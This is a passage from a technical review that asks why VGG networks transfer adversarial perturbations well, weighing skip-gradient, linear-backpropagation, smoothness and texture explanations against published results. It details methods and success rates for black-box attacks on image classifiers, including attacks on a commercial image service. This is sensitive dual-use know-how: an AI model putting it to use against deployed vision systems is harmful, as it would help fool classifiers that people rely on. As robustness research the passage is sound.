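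All eight surrogates have skip connections, so the experiments compare two ways of attacking a residual network, not a residual network with a plain one. This limits both the claim about VGG and Wu and colleagues' conclusion that skip connections make transferable attacks easier to craft. They showed that an attacker can exploit skip connections in a network that has them, but attacks crafted on a plain network of the same depth might have transferred better or worse than attacks crafted on an ordinary ResNet.

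Ravikumar and colleagues cite the SGM paper for a different purpose, to explain why ResNets were easier to fool than VGGs in their matrix. Their explanation concerns targets, while SGM changes how the attacker uses the surrogate. Even if the explanation were true, it would not show whether VGGs make good surrogates.

Wu and colleagues' figures don't support the claim about targets either. With DenseNet-201 as the surrogate, ResNet-152 was only two percentage points easier to fool than VGG-19 under PGD, and it was 11 points harder to fool under FGSM (38.9% against 49.9%). The targets closest to a matched pair are Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2, which need similar amounts of computation and differ mainly in the skip connections. Inception-ResNet-v2, which has the skip connections, was harder to fool under every attack from both surrogates.

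Later work also suggests that the gain does not depend on skip connections. Wang and colleagues applied the same decay to Inception-v3, which has none. Its blocks run branches of one, two or three convolutions in parallel, and they multiplied the gradient by γ for each convolution it passed through. With γ = 0.6 and PGD, the attack success rate rose from 29.7% to 45.4% on VGG-16 and from 13.8% to 20.8% on ResNet-152. They conclude that gradients from shorter paths should dominate those from longer ones.

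It isn't obvious what this predicts for VGG. VGG-16 has a single path through all 16 layers, so an attacker can't favour a shorter one. But that path is short compared with the average path in ResNet-152, which would cross 25 of the 50 residual modules, or about 75 convolutions, if every path counted equally. This comparison is crude because the paths don't contribute equally to the gradient, and whether VGG counts as a network with a short path or a long one depends on how much each ResNet path contributes.

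Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, which assumes that perturbations that move an image away from the training data fool most networks. They measure how well an attack's direction aligns with the direction that moves the image away from that data. For a particular loss and a model with one residual block and two input values, they prove that some γ below 1 gives better alignment than the ordinary gradient under certain conditions, including limits on the first and second derivatives of the residual module. The proof compares two gradients of the same residual model, so it doesn't apply to plain networks.

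### Can surrogate-specific gradients rescue the explanation?

These results could still be consistent with the idea that VGG transfers well because it lacks skip connections. Gradients through residual modules may mostly reflect peculiarities of the surrogate, while gradients through skip connections reflect what many networks share. Ordinary backpropagation mixes the two, so a perturbation made on a ResNet would fit that ResNet too closely. SGM would correct this by reducing the surrogate-specific part, and VGG would not need the correction because it has no residual modules.

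Overfitting to the surrogate is a common idea in this field. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025), for example, describes weakening the residual gradients as a way to reduce it. But VGG's gradient passes through convolutions at every layer, and those could be as specific to VGG as residual modules are to a ResNet. Overfitting can explain VGG's strength as a surrogate only if a plain network's layers learn features more widely shared across models, and nobody has given a strong reason why they should.

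Some of the evidence fits this reading. If the residual modules cause overfitting, SGM should help more in attacks with many steps, where overfitting is worse. From ResNet-152 to VGG-19, SGM added 35 points to the success rate of ten-step PGD but fewer than six to that of one-step FGSM, which rose from 42.0% to 47.5%. (The decay was weaker for FGSM, with γ = 0.5, so the two gains aren't fully comparable.) The ordinary attacks also transferred less well to VGG-19 from deeper ResNets, which have more residual modules. But against SENet-154 and Inception-v3, deeper surrogates tended to do better.

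Other results fit the overfitting explanation badly. If the residual gradient contained information specific to the surrogate, discarding some of it should weaken an attack on the surrogate itself. But with FGSM and a budget of 16, SGM raised the success rate against ResNet-152 itself from 71.5% to 76.9%, and against DenseNet-201 itself from 81.5% to 87.7%. Wu and colleagues suggest that a single gradient becomes unreliable as the perturbation grows, and that the skip gradient, which carries more low-level information, stays accurate for larger perturbations. On that view, the residual gradient poorly predicts even the surrogate's own loss at a distance of 16, which is a different problem from overfitting.

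Methods that don't distinguish between paths can also greatly improve transfer. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran many attacks from the same ResNet-50 with a budget of 16 and ten steps. MI-FGSM fooled VGG-16 on 57.9% of images and Inception-v3 on 37.4%. A variant that corrects each gradient with the average gradient at nearby points reached 70.8% and 57.3%. This variant treats the network as a whole, so local noise that has little to do with residual modules may be part of the reason a ResNet's ordinary gradient transfers poorly.

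DenseNets are also evidence against the idea that skip connections make ordinary gradients transfer badly. Wu and colleagues count about 30 times as many skip connections for SGM to manipulate in DenseNet-201 as in ResNet-152, yet under plain PGD DenseNet-201 was the better surrogate on all five targets that the two have in common.

Using ordinary gradients throughout, Benz and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 without normalization was a much stronger surrogate than the original VGG-19, even though it kept all its skip connections and residual modules. Residual modules therefore don't have to spoil a surrogate's gradient. Skip connections aren't needed to explain why batch normalization makes ResNet-50 a worse surrogate, because it also made VGG-19 worse, and VGG-19 has no residual modules.

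This doesn't show that skip connections are harmless in a ResNet with normalization. The effects of the two components might not simply add up.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would train the same network with and without skip connections, keep everything else the same, and use both versions as surrogates against the same targets. If the lack of skip connections explains VGG's strength, attacks made on the plain version with ordinary gradients should transfer better, and SGM should narrow the gap.

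Adding normalization as a second factor would show whether the two interact. That takes four networks:

| | With batch normalization | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With skip connections | an ordinary ResNet | a ResNet like the strongest ordinary surrogate of Benz and colleagues |
| Without skip connections | a plain network, like a normalized VGG | a plain network, like the original VGG |

If normalization is the main cause, each network in the right-hand column should be a better surrogate than the one to its left. If skip connections hurt surrogates, each network in the bottom row should be better than the one above it. The targets should come from other families, and each cell needs several training runs.

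The 34-layer networks that He and colleagues trained with and without skip connections differ by 3.5 points in top-1 error, so a difference in transfer between them could come from accuracy. Their 18-layer pair would be a better choice, because the two networks have almost the same error, about 28%. They are also close to VGG-16 and VGG-19 in depth.

The ResNet can be trained without normalization by using Fixup, which sets the starting weights so that training stays stable. Benz and colleagues found that Fixup gave almost the same accuracy as batch normalization and a higher LIGS. Fixup relies on the residual structure, so the plain network would need a different starting scheme, but a plain network of this depth can train without normalization, as the original VGGs did.

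Nobody appears to have published this comparison for ImageNet. Benz and colleagues removed skip connections only to measure LIGS.

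## Linear backpropagation, smoothness and gradient similarity

Goodfellow and colleagues used the near-linearity of networks to explain both why tiny perturbations fool them and why those perturbations transfer. Linear classifiers trained on the same photographs should end up with similar weights, so a perturbation aligned with the weights of one should also fool another. If deep networks behave roughly like linear classifiers, the most linear network should make the best surrogate.

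Gradient linearity would explain VGG's strength if more linear gradients transferred better and VGG's gradients were more linear than a ResNet's. Guo, Li and Chen (2020) tested the first condition in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* and found strong support for it, but they didn't test the second.

### Deleting ReLUs from VGG-19

The simplest way to make a network more linear is to delete some of its ReLUs. Guo and colleagues took a VGG-19 with batch normalization and 93.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and deleted every ReLU in the last two of its five groups of convolutions. They then trained the altered network further to recover some of the lost accuracy. After each epoch, they attacked it with a perturbation budget of 7.65 on the 0–255 scale and tested the resulting images on a wide ResNet, a ResNeXt (a ResNet with parallel branches in its residual modules)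 and a DenseNet. The table gives the average success rate over the three targets, in percent.

| Surrogate | FGSM | I-FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-19 with all its ReLUs | 40.6 | 63.7 |
| ReLUs deleted, no further training | 29.0 | 76.4 |
| ReLUs deleted, best epoch of further training | 56.2 | 91.5 |

The last row is optimistic, because choosing the best epoch requires knowing the results on the targets. But the altered network was a better surrogate than the original at every epoch after the first. A network trained from scratch without those ReLUs also beat the original, so the gain doesn't depend on inheriting the original's weights.

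Deleting more ReLUs helps only up to a point. The network becomes less accurate, and Guo and colleagues argue that an inaccurate surrogate has gradients unlike those of its targets. The drop under FGSM in the second row fits that argument.

### Skipping ReLUs only in the backward pass

To avoid the loss of accuracy, they left the network as it was when computing its predictions and ignored ReLUs only when computing the gradient. They call this linear backpropagation. For a network with weight matrices W₁ to W_d, the ordinary gradient is

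∇ₓL = W₁D₁ W₂D₂ ⋯ W_{d−1}D_{d−1} W_d · ∂L/∂z

where z is the vector of output scores and each Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix, with a 1 for every ReLU that is on and a 0 for every ReLU that is off. Linear backpropagation leaves out the D's from layer k onward:

∇̃ₓL = W₁D₁ ⋯ W_{k−1}D_{k−1} · W_k W_{k+1} ⋯ W_d · ∂L/∂z

A made-up network has two inputs and two hidden units, a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = −2x₁ + 3x₂, and its loss is ReLU(a₁) + 2·ReLU(a₂). At the input (4, 1), a₁ is 5 and a₂ is −5, so the second unit is off and the loss is 5. The ordinary gradient comes from the first unit alone and is (1, 1). The linear gradient includes both units and is (1 − 4, 1 + 6) = (−3, 7).

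With a budget of 2, an FGSM step along the ordinary gradient reaches (6, 3) and a loss of 9. A step along the linear gradient reaches (2, 3), where the second unit has switched on and the loss is 15. With a budget of 1, the linear step reaches (3, 2), where a₂ is 0 and the loss is still 5, while the ordinary step raises the loss to 7. On the surrogate itself, the linear gradient raises the loss more than the ordinary gradient only if the perturbation is large enough to switch on units that were off.

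Suppose the target has the same weights but adds 6 to a₂, so that its second unit is on at (4, 1). Its gradient is (−3, 7), the same as the surrogate's linear gradient, but its cosine with the surrogate's ordinary gradient is only 0.37. With a budget of 1, the ordinary step raises the target's loss from 7 to 11, and the linear step raises it to 17, even though that step had no effect on the surrogate. Linear backpropagation may help because networks share features but differ in which ReLUs are on for a given image. This is a guess, since Guo and colleagues didn't compare on-off patterns between networks.

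*A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2021) analyses a two-layer network of this kind with random Gaussian weights. It assumes that a best adversarial image x* exists and that the attack moves x towards it in small steps. On average, the linear gradient is proportional to x − x*, so each step points directly at x*. The ordinary gradient has an extra term that depends on the angle between x and x*, which turns the steps away from that direction. The paper proves that after any number of steps, the linear version is on average at least as close to x* as the ordinary one. The theorem concerns attacks on a single network, so it doesn't explain why the images should fool another one.

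A ResNet needs an extra correction. In a residual block, whose derivative is 1 + WᵢDᵢWᵢ₊₁ in this notation, leaving out Dᵢ usually makes the second term larger, and a smaller share of the gradient then comes through the skip connection. The skip gradient method had shown that attackers want the opposite. Guo and colleagues therefore use 1 + αᵢWᵢWᵢ₊₁, with

αᵢ = ‖WᵢDᵢWᵢ₊₁‖ / ‖WᵢWᵢ₊₁‖

If the ordinary term has size 0.6 and the linear term has size 1.5, αᵢ is 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. The residual module's gradient then keeps its ordinary size but has the direction of the linear term.

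### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The CIFAR-10 surrogate was VGG-19 with batch normalization, again with linear backpropagation through its last two groups of convolutions. The ImageNet surrogate was ResNet-50, where linear backpropagation skipped some of the ReLUs in the last eight of the 16 blocks. Each experiment used five targets other than the surrogate and 5,000 images that all the targets classified correctly. I-FGSM took 100 steps on CIFAR-10 and 300 on ImageNet, enough for its success rate to level off.

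| Surrogate | Budget (0–255) | FGSM | FGSM, linear | I-FGSM | I-FGSM, linear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-19 with batch norm., CIFAR-10 | 7.65 | 35.6 | 49.2 | 51.5 | 78.4 |
| | 12.75 | 55.1 | 69.8 | 71.2 | 92.8 |
| | 25.5 | 78.2 | 84.2 | 84.5 | 99.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 7.65 | 26.2 | 28.6 | 22.2 | 46.2 |
| | 12.75 | 36.1 | 39.5 | 38.6 | 75.5 |
| | 25.5 | 56.0 | 60.3 | 63.1 | 96.9 |

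The gains are very large under I-FGSM on both datasets, but under FGSM they are moderate on CIFAR-10 and only two to four points on ImageNet. This fits the idea that many small steps adapt the perturbation to the surrogate's own on-off pattern, and that ignoring part of that pattern prevents this adaptation. It fits less well with the idea that the main benefit is a linear gradient staying valid over a long step, because FGSM should then gain the most.

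Other surrogates and attacks gave similar results. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate on ImageNet, linear backpropagation raised PGD's success rate from 44.1% to 87.3% at a budget of 16. With ResNet-50 and a budget of 12.75, linear backpropagation succeeded 75.5% of the time, the skip gradient method 52.1%, and the two combined 78.9%. So linear backpropagation provides most of the benefit on a ResNet without further favouring the skip connections.

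Linear backpropagation also improved some attacks on the surrogate itself. FGSM with a budget of 7.65 fooled VGG-19 on 66.7% of images with the ordinary gradient and on 92.5% with the linear one. The ordinary gradient poorly predicted even VGG-19's own loss at that distance, as the skip-gradient results had already suggested for ResNet-152.

These experiments are good evidence that an attacker does better with a more linear backward pass. They are weaker evidence for Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis, because the forward pass is no more linear than before. The experiments that deleted ReLUs come closer to testing the hypothesis, but they cover only one architecture on CIFAR-10.

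### Is VGG more linear than a ResNet?

ReLU counts alone don't show that VGG is more linear than ResNet. VGG has no skip connections, so every path through the network has the same number of ReLUs, 15 in VGG-16 and 18 in VGG-19. In ResNet-50, the path through every residual module has 49, but a path that takes only the skip connections has far fewer. In ResNet-v2, the version in the 2018 comparison, no ReLU follows the additions.

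Max-pooling is also a disadvantage for VGG as a surrogate. Suppose the four values in a 2 × 2 block are 5.0, 4.9, 2 and 1. Only the 5.0 receives a gradient; the other three get zero. If the perturbation raises the 4.9 to 5.1, the whole gradient moves to that position. VGG has five max-pooling layers, while ResNets and DenseNets have one near the input and then reduce resolution with strided convolutions or average pooling, which are linear. Guo and colleagues' linear backpropagation skips only ReLUs, so their results don't show how much max-pooling hurts transfer.

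These counts are inconclusive because they don't show how often ReLUs and pooling layers switch within the perturbation budget, which is what matters. LIGS, the gradient-stability measure of Benz and colleagues, is closer to a direct measurement. In their small CIFAR-10 networks, batch normalization lowered LIGS and skip connections hardly changed it. This suggests that the original VGG has steadier gradients than a normalized ResNet mainly because it lacks normalization.

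Guo and colleagues also ran PGD from a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which allows a rough comparison with their VGG-19 results. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the five target models attacked from both surrogates.

| Surrogate | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-19, ordinary gradient | 27.9 | 61.0 | 86.5 |
| ResNet-18, ordinary gradient | 33.9 | 64.7 | 86.8 |
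| VGG-19, linear backpropagation | 46.4 | 84.1 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-18, linear backpropagation | 47.2 | 78.3 | 91.5 |

VGG-19 gained more from linear backpropagation than ResNet-18 did at every budget. With a budget of 8, its success rate rose by 23 points and ResNet-18's by 14. This is evidence against the idea that VGG architectures are inherently more linear, since a network whose gradients were already more linear should have less to gain. The evidence isn't decisive, because the VGG-19 had batch normalization, the method changes only part of each network, and the correction for residual blocks may limit what a ResNet can gain.

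VGG-19 also did not outperform ResNet-18 here with ordinary gradients. Three of the five targets are residual networks, which may favour ResNet-18, but it was also slightly ahead on the other two.

### Smoothness and similarity

A surrogate with steady gradients is useful only if those gradients point in a direction that also raises the target's loss. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* treats these as two separate properties, smoothness and gradient similarity. Smoothness depends only on the surrogate and is measured by σ, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the pixels. A smaller σ means a smoother model. If σ stays below some value along a perturbation δ, the gradient changes by at most that value times ‖δ‖. Gradient similarity is the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's at the same image.

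The paper proves a lower bound on the probability that an image fools both networks, though a later revision corrects an error in the proof. The bound rises when the surrogate is smoother and when the two networks' gradients are more alike. It has roughly the form C − k√(1 − S), where S is the lowest gradient similarity over all images. The experiments use averages instead, so the theorem gives the direction of each effect but not its size.

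In networks built from ReLUs and max-pooling, the output scores are exactly linear in the pixels until one of these units switches. The second derivatives used to measure smoothness at an image therefore come only from the loss function applied to the scores. They don't reflect ReLUs that switch on partway through the perturbation, even though linear backpropagation helps by allowing for those ReLUs. Comparing gradients at two separate points, as LIGS does, would capture their effect.

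"Why Does Little Robustness Help?" examines why surrogates adversarially trained on slightly perturbed images transfer better than ordinary ones, and why the gain disappears as the training perturbations grow. Adversarial training minimizes the worst loss near each image. At an image where the loss is already at a minimum, the worst rise in loss within a distance ‖δ‖ is about ½σ‖δ‖², so the training penalizes the curvature σ. In the paper's measurements, smoothness improved quickly with the first small increases in perturbation size and then hardly at all, while gradient similarity kept falling slowly. The best surrogates were trained with small perturbations, where the gain in smoothness still outweighed the loss of similarity.

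They then compared other ways of training the same architecture, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The next table shows PGD success with a budget of 8 against a VGG-16 target, and the gradient similarity between ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. One method penalizes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and another penalizes the gradient of the output scores with respect to the pixels. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) instead minimizes the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights.

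| Training of the surrogate | Gradient similarity, CIFAR-10 | Success, CIFAR-10 | Success, ImageNette |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 71.4 | 28.7 |
| Penalty on the loss gradient | 0.139 | 93.2 | 62.5 |
| Penalty on the score gradients | 0.185 | 91.3 | 68.5 |
| SAM | 0.196 | 94.1 | 58.7 |
| SAM and penalty on the score gradients | 0.219 | 96.6 | 76.6 |

A cosine of 0.141 is well above chance, since two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The loss-gradient penalty left similarity unchanged but raised attack success by 22 points, so the gain must come from smoothness or something that accompanies it. SAM made the surrogate less smooth than the penalties did but gave it more similar gradients, and it worked better than they did on CIFAR-10 but worse on ImageNette. Combining the two approaches worked best on both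 datasets.

Data augmentation and label smoothing made surrogates worse. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another, and label smoothing gives the wrong classes a little of the correct label's probability. All three strongly reduced gradient similarity. With CutMix at its strongest setting, attack success on the CIFAR-10 VGG-16 fell from 71.4% to 15.7%. PyTorch trained its more accurate set of ResNet-50 weights with all three methods, so if PyTorch's original VGG-16 is a better surrogate than that ResNet-50, the difference may have little to do with architecture.

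Across all the surrogates tested, smoothness and similarity together explained 77 to 92% of the variance in success rates on CIFAR-10 and 69 to 85% on ImageNette. Accuracy correlated little with success. As the perturbation budget rose from 4 to 16, success correlated more strongly with smoothness on CIFAR-10 and less strongly with similarity. This makes sense because larger perturbations leave the region where the starting gradient is still accurate.

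The gains carried over to commercial image services. On Alibaba's service with a budget of 16, the success rate was 52.2% for ordinary surrogates, 82.6% after mild adversarial training and 60.0% after stronger adversarial training. Mao and colleagues had found no strong effect of adversarial training on such services, possibly because averaging weak and strong versions together hides an effect that first rises and then falls.

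These are strong results about training recipes. But within each dataset all the surrogates have the same architecture, and VGG-16 appears only as a target, so a factor that distinguishes well-trained ResNet-18s from badly trained ones may not distinguish VGGs from ResNets.

### Flat regions of the loss

Gubri and colleagues reject the robust-feature explanation of why early stopping improves transfer, and think the effect comes from the surrogate's weights. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten after epochs 50 and 100. For all nine targets, the surrogate transferred best between epochs 51 and 55, just after the first drop in learning rate. On ImageNet, where the rate dropped at epochs 30 and 60, the best epoch was 31, 35, 62 or 67 for every target except the two vision transformers.

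Five more CIFAR-10 surrogates each had a single learning-rate cut, at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. Transfer peaked after the cut each time, except at epoch 25, when the network had not finished its initial phase of learning. With no cut, transfer levelled off and never peaked. The experiment is convincing because moving the cut moves the peak, which a fixed order of feature learning doesn't predict.

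At each cut in the learning rate, the sharpness of the loss fell abruptly, then slowly rose while transfer declined. Sharpness here means how steeply the training loss curves as the weights change, whereas smoothness in the previous section concerned changes to the pixels. They think a high learning rate makes training bounce between the walls of a valley in the loss. After the cut, training descends into the valley, and if it continues, it falls into narrow holes where the features become too specific to transfer.

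They tested this by training surrogates to avoid sharp regions. SAM gave better surrogates than ordinary training at every epoch. RFN, their variant that looks for much larger flat regions, beat early stopping by up to 47 points and worked best after the full training run. RFN and normal training gave similar ordinary accuracy, so the gain was specific to transfer.

Flat weights and smooth input gradients are related but not the same. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* found that SAM only modestly improved smoothness with respect to pixels, but aligned the surrogate's gradients with those from every other kind of training tested. One speculative explanation is that a network with weights in a flat region behaves like an average of many nearby networks, and the gradient of that average contains fewer peculiarities of any one of them. This raises the possibility that VGG's original training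 run ended in an unusually flat region. Gubri and colleagues used VGG-13 and VGG-19 only as targets, so their results are not evidence either way.

### Adversarially trained surrogates

Adversarial training should improve a surrogate's smoothness, and the December 2025 study by Awad and colleagues measured its effect on transfer across a wider range of architectures. They adversarially trained 36 ImageNet networks with a budget of 2 on the 0–255 scale and took ordinary versions of the same architectures from TensorFlow's collection. For the transfer tests, they used both versions of DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNet-v2 and a small vision transformer as surrogates. The targets were both versions of eight larger networks, 16 in total. They perturbed 2,000 images with a budget of 16.

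The adversarially trained surrogates led by only about six points on ordinary targets. Adversarially trained targets were 48.1% accurate on images from ordinary surrogates but only 13.2% accurate on images from adversarially trained ones. Accuracy fell to 9.0% when the surrogates and targets were all convolutional and adversarially trained.

Smoothness alone would not explain this difference, because the surrogates are the same in both cases. Gradient similarity could, if adversarially trained networks resemble one another more than they resemble ordinary networks. Awad and colleagues measured neither, but they offer a related explanation based on which pixels matter most to each network's prediction. In an image of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and background. They argue that many networks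 use the larger parts, so attacks on those parts transfer, though a few example images are weak evidence for this.

The choice of attack may also have shrunk the difference. The study used MIG, which averages the gradient over 20 versions of the image between black and full brightness before each step, then adds momentum. Averaging smooths a rough surrogate's gradient, so an ordinary surrogate may have been at less of a disadvantage than under I-FGSM. All the adversarial training used one budget, so the study can't show whether stronger training would have reduced transfer to ordinary targets.

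### What the account would have to show about VGG

If smoothness and gradient similarity explain VGG's strength, the original VGG should score better on at least one of them than the surrogates it beats, by enough to account for its lead. The comparison should use the same weights as the transfer experiments, because training can affect both properties as much as architecture does.

A smoothness test has to cover the distance an attack moves the image. Benz and colleagues measured LIGS with noise of about 2.5 per pixel value, while an attack may change each value by 16. Over that larger distance, VGG's few ReLUs might keep its gradient steady, or its five max-pooling layers might make the gradient change abruptly. Comparing the gradients at the original and perturbed images would show which effect is larger.

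For gradient similarity to explain why VGG is a strong surrogate, VGG's gradient would have to be closer than a ResNet's or DenseNet's to the gradients of most other target networks, such as an Inception or a MobileNet. The cosine similarity between VGG's gradient and a ResNet's can't explain it, because it is the same whichever network is the surrogate.

The two explanations also predict different effects of the perturbation budget. If VGG's lead comes from smoothness, it should be small at a budget of 4 and grow towards 16, whereas a lead that comes from gradient similarity should already be there at 4. VGG's clear lead under FGSM in Liu and colleagues' work fits smoothness better.

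AlexNet is a good test of any such explanation. It was a weaker surrogate than VGG in 2018, yet its gradients may well be steadier because it has only seven ReLUs in sequence. The explanation holds only if AlexNet's gradients turn out to be less similar than VGG's to those of modern networks.

Finally, an experimenter could test whether smoothness causes VGG's lead by training a ResNet-50 with a penalty on its score gradients until it is as smooth as the original VGG-19. If smoothness is the cause, VGG should lose its lead on the targets where it has one. Attacking both networks with linear backpropagation should also narrow the gap, because it would give the ResNet some of the linearity that VGG supposedly already has.

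## Texture, robust early layers and the parallel with style transfer

Neural style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another, works well with VGG and badly with ResNets, much like transfer attacks in the 2018 comparison. Both tasks keep a classifier's weights fixed and use its gradients to change an image's pixels. Researchers have drawn two possible explanations from this parallel. VGG's early layers may be unusually hard to disturb with small perturbations, or VGG may rely more on texture than other networks do.

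### How style transfer uses a classifier

The standard method starts from a content image, such as a photograph of a street, and changes its pixels to lower a weighted sum of two losses:

α · L_content + β · L_style

L_content measures how far the new image's activations have moved from the photograph's at one layer of the classifier. L_style compares the new image with the style image, such as a painting, through their Gram matrices at several layers. A Gram matrix has one entry for each pair of channels:

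G_ij = Σₖ F_ik F_jk

Here F_ik is the activation of channel i at position k. Suppose a channel that detects blue has activations 1, 0 and 2 at three positions, and one that detects curved strokes has 0, 3 and 1. The two channels' entry in the matrix is 1 × 0 + 0 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 2. Shuffling the positions would leave the sum unchanged, so the matrix records which patterns occur together but not where, which is close to what people mean by texture.

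Style transfer with VGG-19 usually reproduces the painting's colours, textures and brush strokes. Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021) found in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer* that ResNet-50, although a better classifier, mostly transferred low-level colour patterns and produced much noisier images.

### VGG as a learner of ResNet-50's features

Nakano (2019) proposed in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer* that VGG works well for style transfer because it learns fewer non-robust features, the predictive patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. People can't see these features, so if a ResNet depends on them, the optimizer can match the painting's features without making the image look like the painting.

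His evidence was a figure by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They perturbed photographs until an ordinary ResNet-50 gave every image in a class the same wrong label, then trained five architectures on the perturbed images with those wrong labels. As in Benz and colleagues' dataset with conflicting features, a network that relied on the robust features would misclassify ordinary photographs. An architecture that classified them well after this training must therefore have learned ResNet-50's non-robust features. ResNet-50's perturbations also fooled the architectures that did well most often after ordinary training. VGG was far behind the others.

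In this figure, VGG is the learner and the target, and ResNet-50 is the only surrogate. The figure therefore does not directly show whether perturbations made on VGG fool other networks. If anything, it makes VGG's strength as a surrogate harder to explain. If attacks transfer because networks share non-robust features, and VGG shares few of ResNet-50's, then perturbations made on VGG should have little effect on ResNet-50.

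Yet Ravikumar and colleagues found on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, that perturbations transferred better from VGGs to ResNets than from ResNets to VGGs. They had seen the same on CIFAR-10. ResNets may be easier targets, which would explain some of the asymmetry, but perturbations from a surrogate that shares few features with its targets should still transfer badly. Possibly VGG's perturbations also change robust features, which Benz and colleagues think transfer better.

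Nakano tested his idea by running the same style-transfer code with an ordinary ResNet-50, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and an ordinary VGG-19. For each image he tried a few settings and picked each network's best output by eye. Adversarial training greatly improved the ResNet's images, which looked about as good as VGG-19's at first glance but were slightly noisier and had some artefacts.

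He concluded that VGG "remains a mystery". If robustness explained its success at style transfer, VGG should be clearly more robust than other networks. Some papers had found it slightly more robust than ResNets, but they had found AlexNet more robust still, and AlexNet was not known for good style transfer. Adversarial robustness might be enough to make style transfer work without being the reason VGG does it well.

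### The robustness of single layers

In their reply to Nakano, Ilyas and colleagues reported that AlexNet does work for style transfer if the losses use a few of its early layers, though the images have a checkerboard pattern. They also found that the choice of network hardly matters for the content loss. An ordinary ResNet is good enough there, so VGG's advantage must come from the style loss, which uses early layers. They therefore measured the robustness of individual layers instead of the network's predictions:

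R(f) = E[max over x′ of ‖f(x′) − f(x₁)‖] / E[‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖]

Here f is the output of a layer, x₁ and x₂ are random images, and x′ can be any image within a small distance of x₁. A lower R means a more robust layer. If the worst small perturbation moves a layer's output by 4, and its outputs for two unrelated photographs differ by 20, R is 0.2. If the perturbation moves the output by 12, R is 0.6.

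The first few layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Ilyas and colleagues then computed the style loss from one layer at a time. Every layer of the adversarially trained ResNet worked for style transfer, even the last, but only the early layers of VGG and AlexNet did.

This could matter for attacks because the gradient passes through the early layers just before it reaches the pixels. If those layers respond strongly to faint patterns that have little effect on other networks, the gradient will point towards those patterns, and the attack will use part of its perturbation budget on them. Robust early layers would reduce this waste. Ilyas and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and AlexNet is evidence against it, since its first layers are also robust but it was a weaker surrogate than VGG in 2018.

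Some remedies help in both style transfer and transfer attacks, though, which gives the parallel some support. Nakano describes earlier work that got style transfer to work with other architectures by randomly shifting, rotating and scaling the image during optimization, and by optimizing its frequency components instead of its pixels. He suspected that the random changes break non-robust features. DI-FGSM similarly resizes and pads the image at random, and it helped the normalized ResNet-50 of Benz and colleagues much more than their original VGG-19. Adversarial training also improves ResNets in both tasks. These two remedies probably work for related reasons in style transfer and transfer attacks.

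### Attacks on VGG-16's intermediate features

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, used VGG's features directly in an attack. They were building a defence, a network that removes perturbations from images, and wanted to train it on perturbations that transfer well. Their attack, self-supervised perturbation or SSP, uses neither labels nor the classification loss. It picks a layer n and solves

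maximize d(Fₙ(x), Fₙ(x′)), with no pixel value changing by more than ε

where Fₙ(x) is the layer's output for the original image, Fₙ(x′) its output for the perturbed one, and d a distance between them. The attack starts from an image with random noise added, because without noise the two outputs would be identical. It then takes small steps along the sign of the gradient, up to 100 of them, with a budget of 16.

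They first compared VGG with AlexNet and SqueezeNet, attacking different layers of each and testing the images on Inception-v3. Images made with VGG transferred best. Its best layer was the last convolution of the third group, which is the seventh of VGG-16's thirteen. They think the earlier layers capture only low-level features and the later ones are too specific to the labels.

The comparison closest to Nakano's experiment uses Inception-ResNet-v2 as its target. Perturbations that distorted VGG-16's features fooled the target more often than perturbations that distorted an ordinary ResNet-50's. Adversarial training made the ResNet-50 a better surrogate, just as it had helped in style transfer. However, the comparison covers only one target, and its results appear in a bar chart without printed values. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was also trained on only a subset of ImageNet, while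 the other two networks were trained on all of it.

Naseer and colleagues attribute this to VGG's ability to destroy non-robust features, which they associate with texture and background. Benz and colleagues would probably say nearly the opposite, that VGG's perturbations transfer because they also change robust features. The SSP experiment can't show which explanation is right because it measured how often images fooled the target, not which features had changed.

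The same paper compares VGG-16 with ResNet-v2-152 under standard attacks, at a perturbation budget of 16. The table gives the percentage of images that the targets misclassified. The ordinary targets are Inception-v3, Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2, and the adversarially trained targets are two versions of Inception-v3 and one of Inception-ResNet-v2. Without an attack, the averages would be 2.3% for the ordinary targets and 4.4% for the adversarially trained ones. DIM is the random resizing and padding method.

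| Attack | ResNet-152, ordinary targets | VGG-16, ordinary targets | ResNet-152, adv. trained targets | VGG-16, adv. trained targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 39.1 | 61.5 | 23.5 | 40.9 |
| I-FGSM | 13.6 | 23.3 | 8.6 | 13.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 56.2 | 77.7 | 27.4 | 51.0 |
| DIM | 82.3 | 82.4 | 39.3 | 59.6 |
| SSP | – | 91.6 | – | 58.6 |

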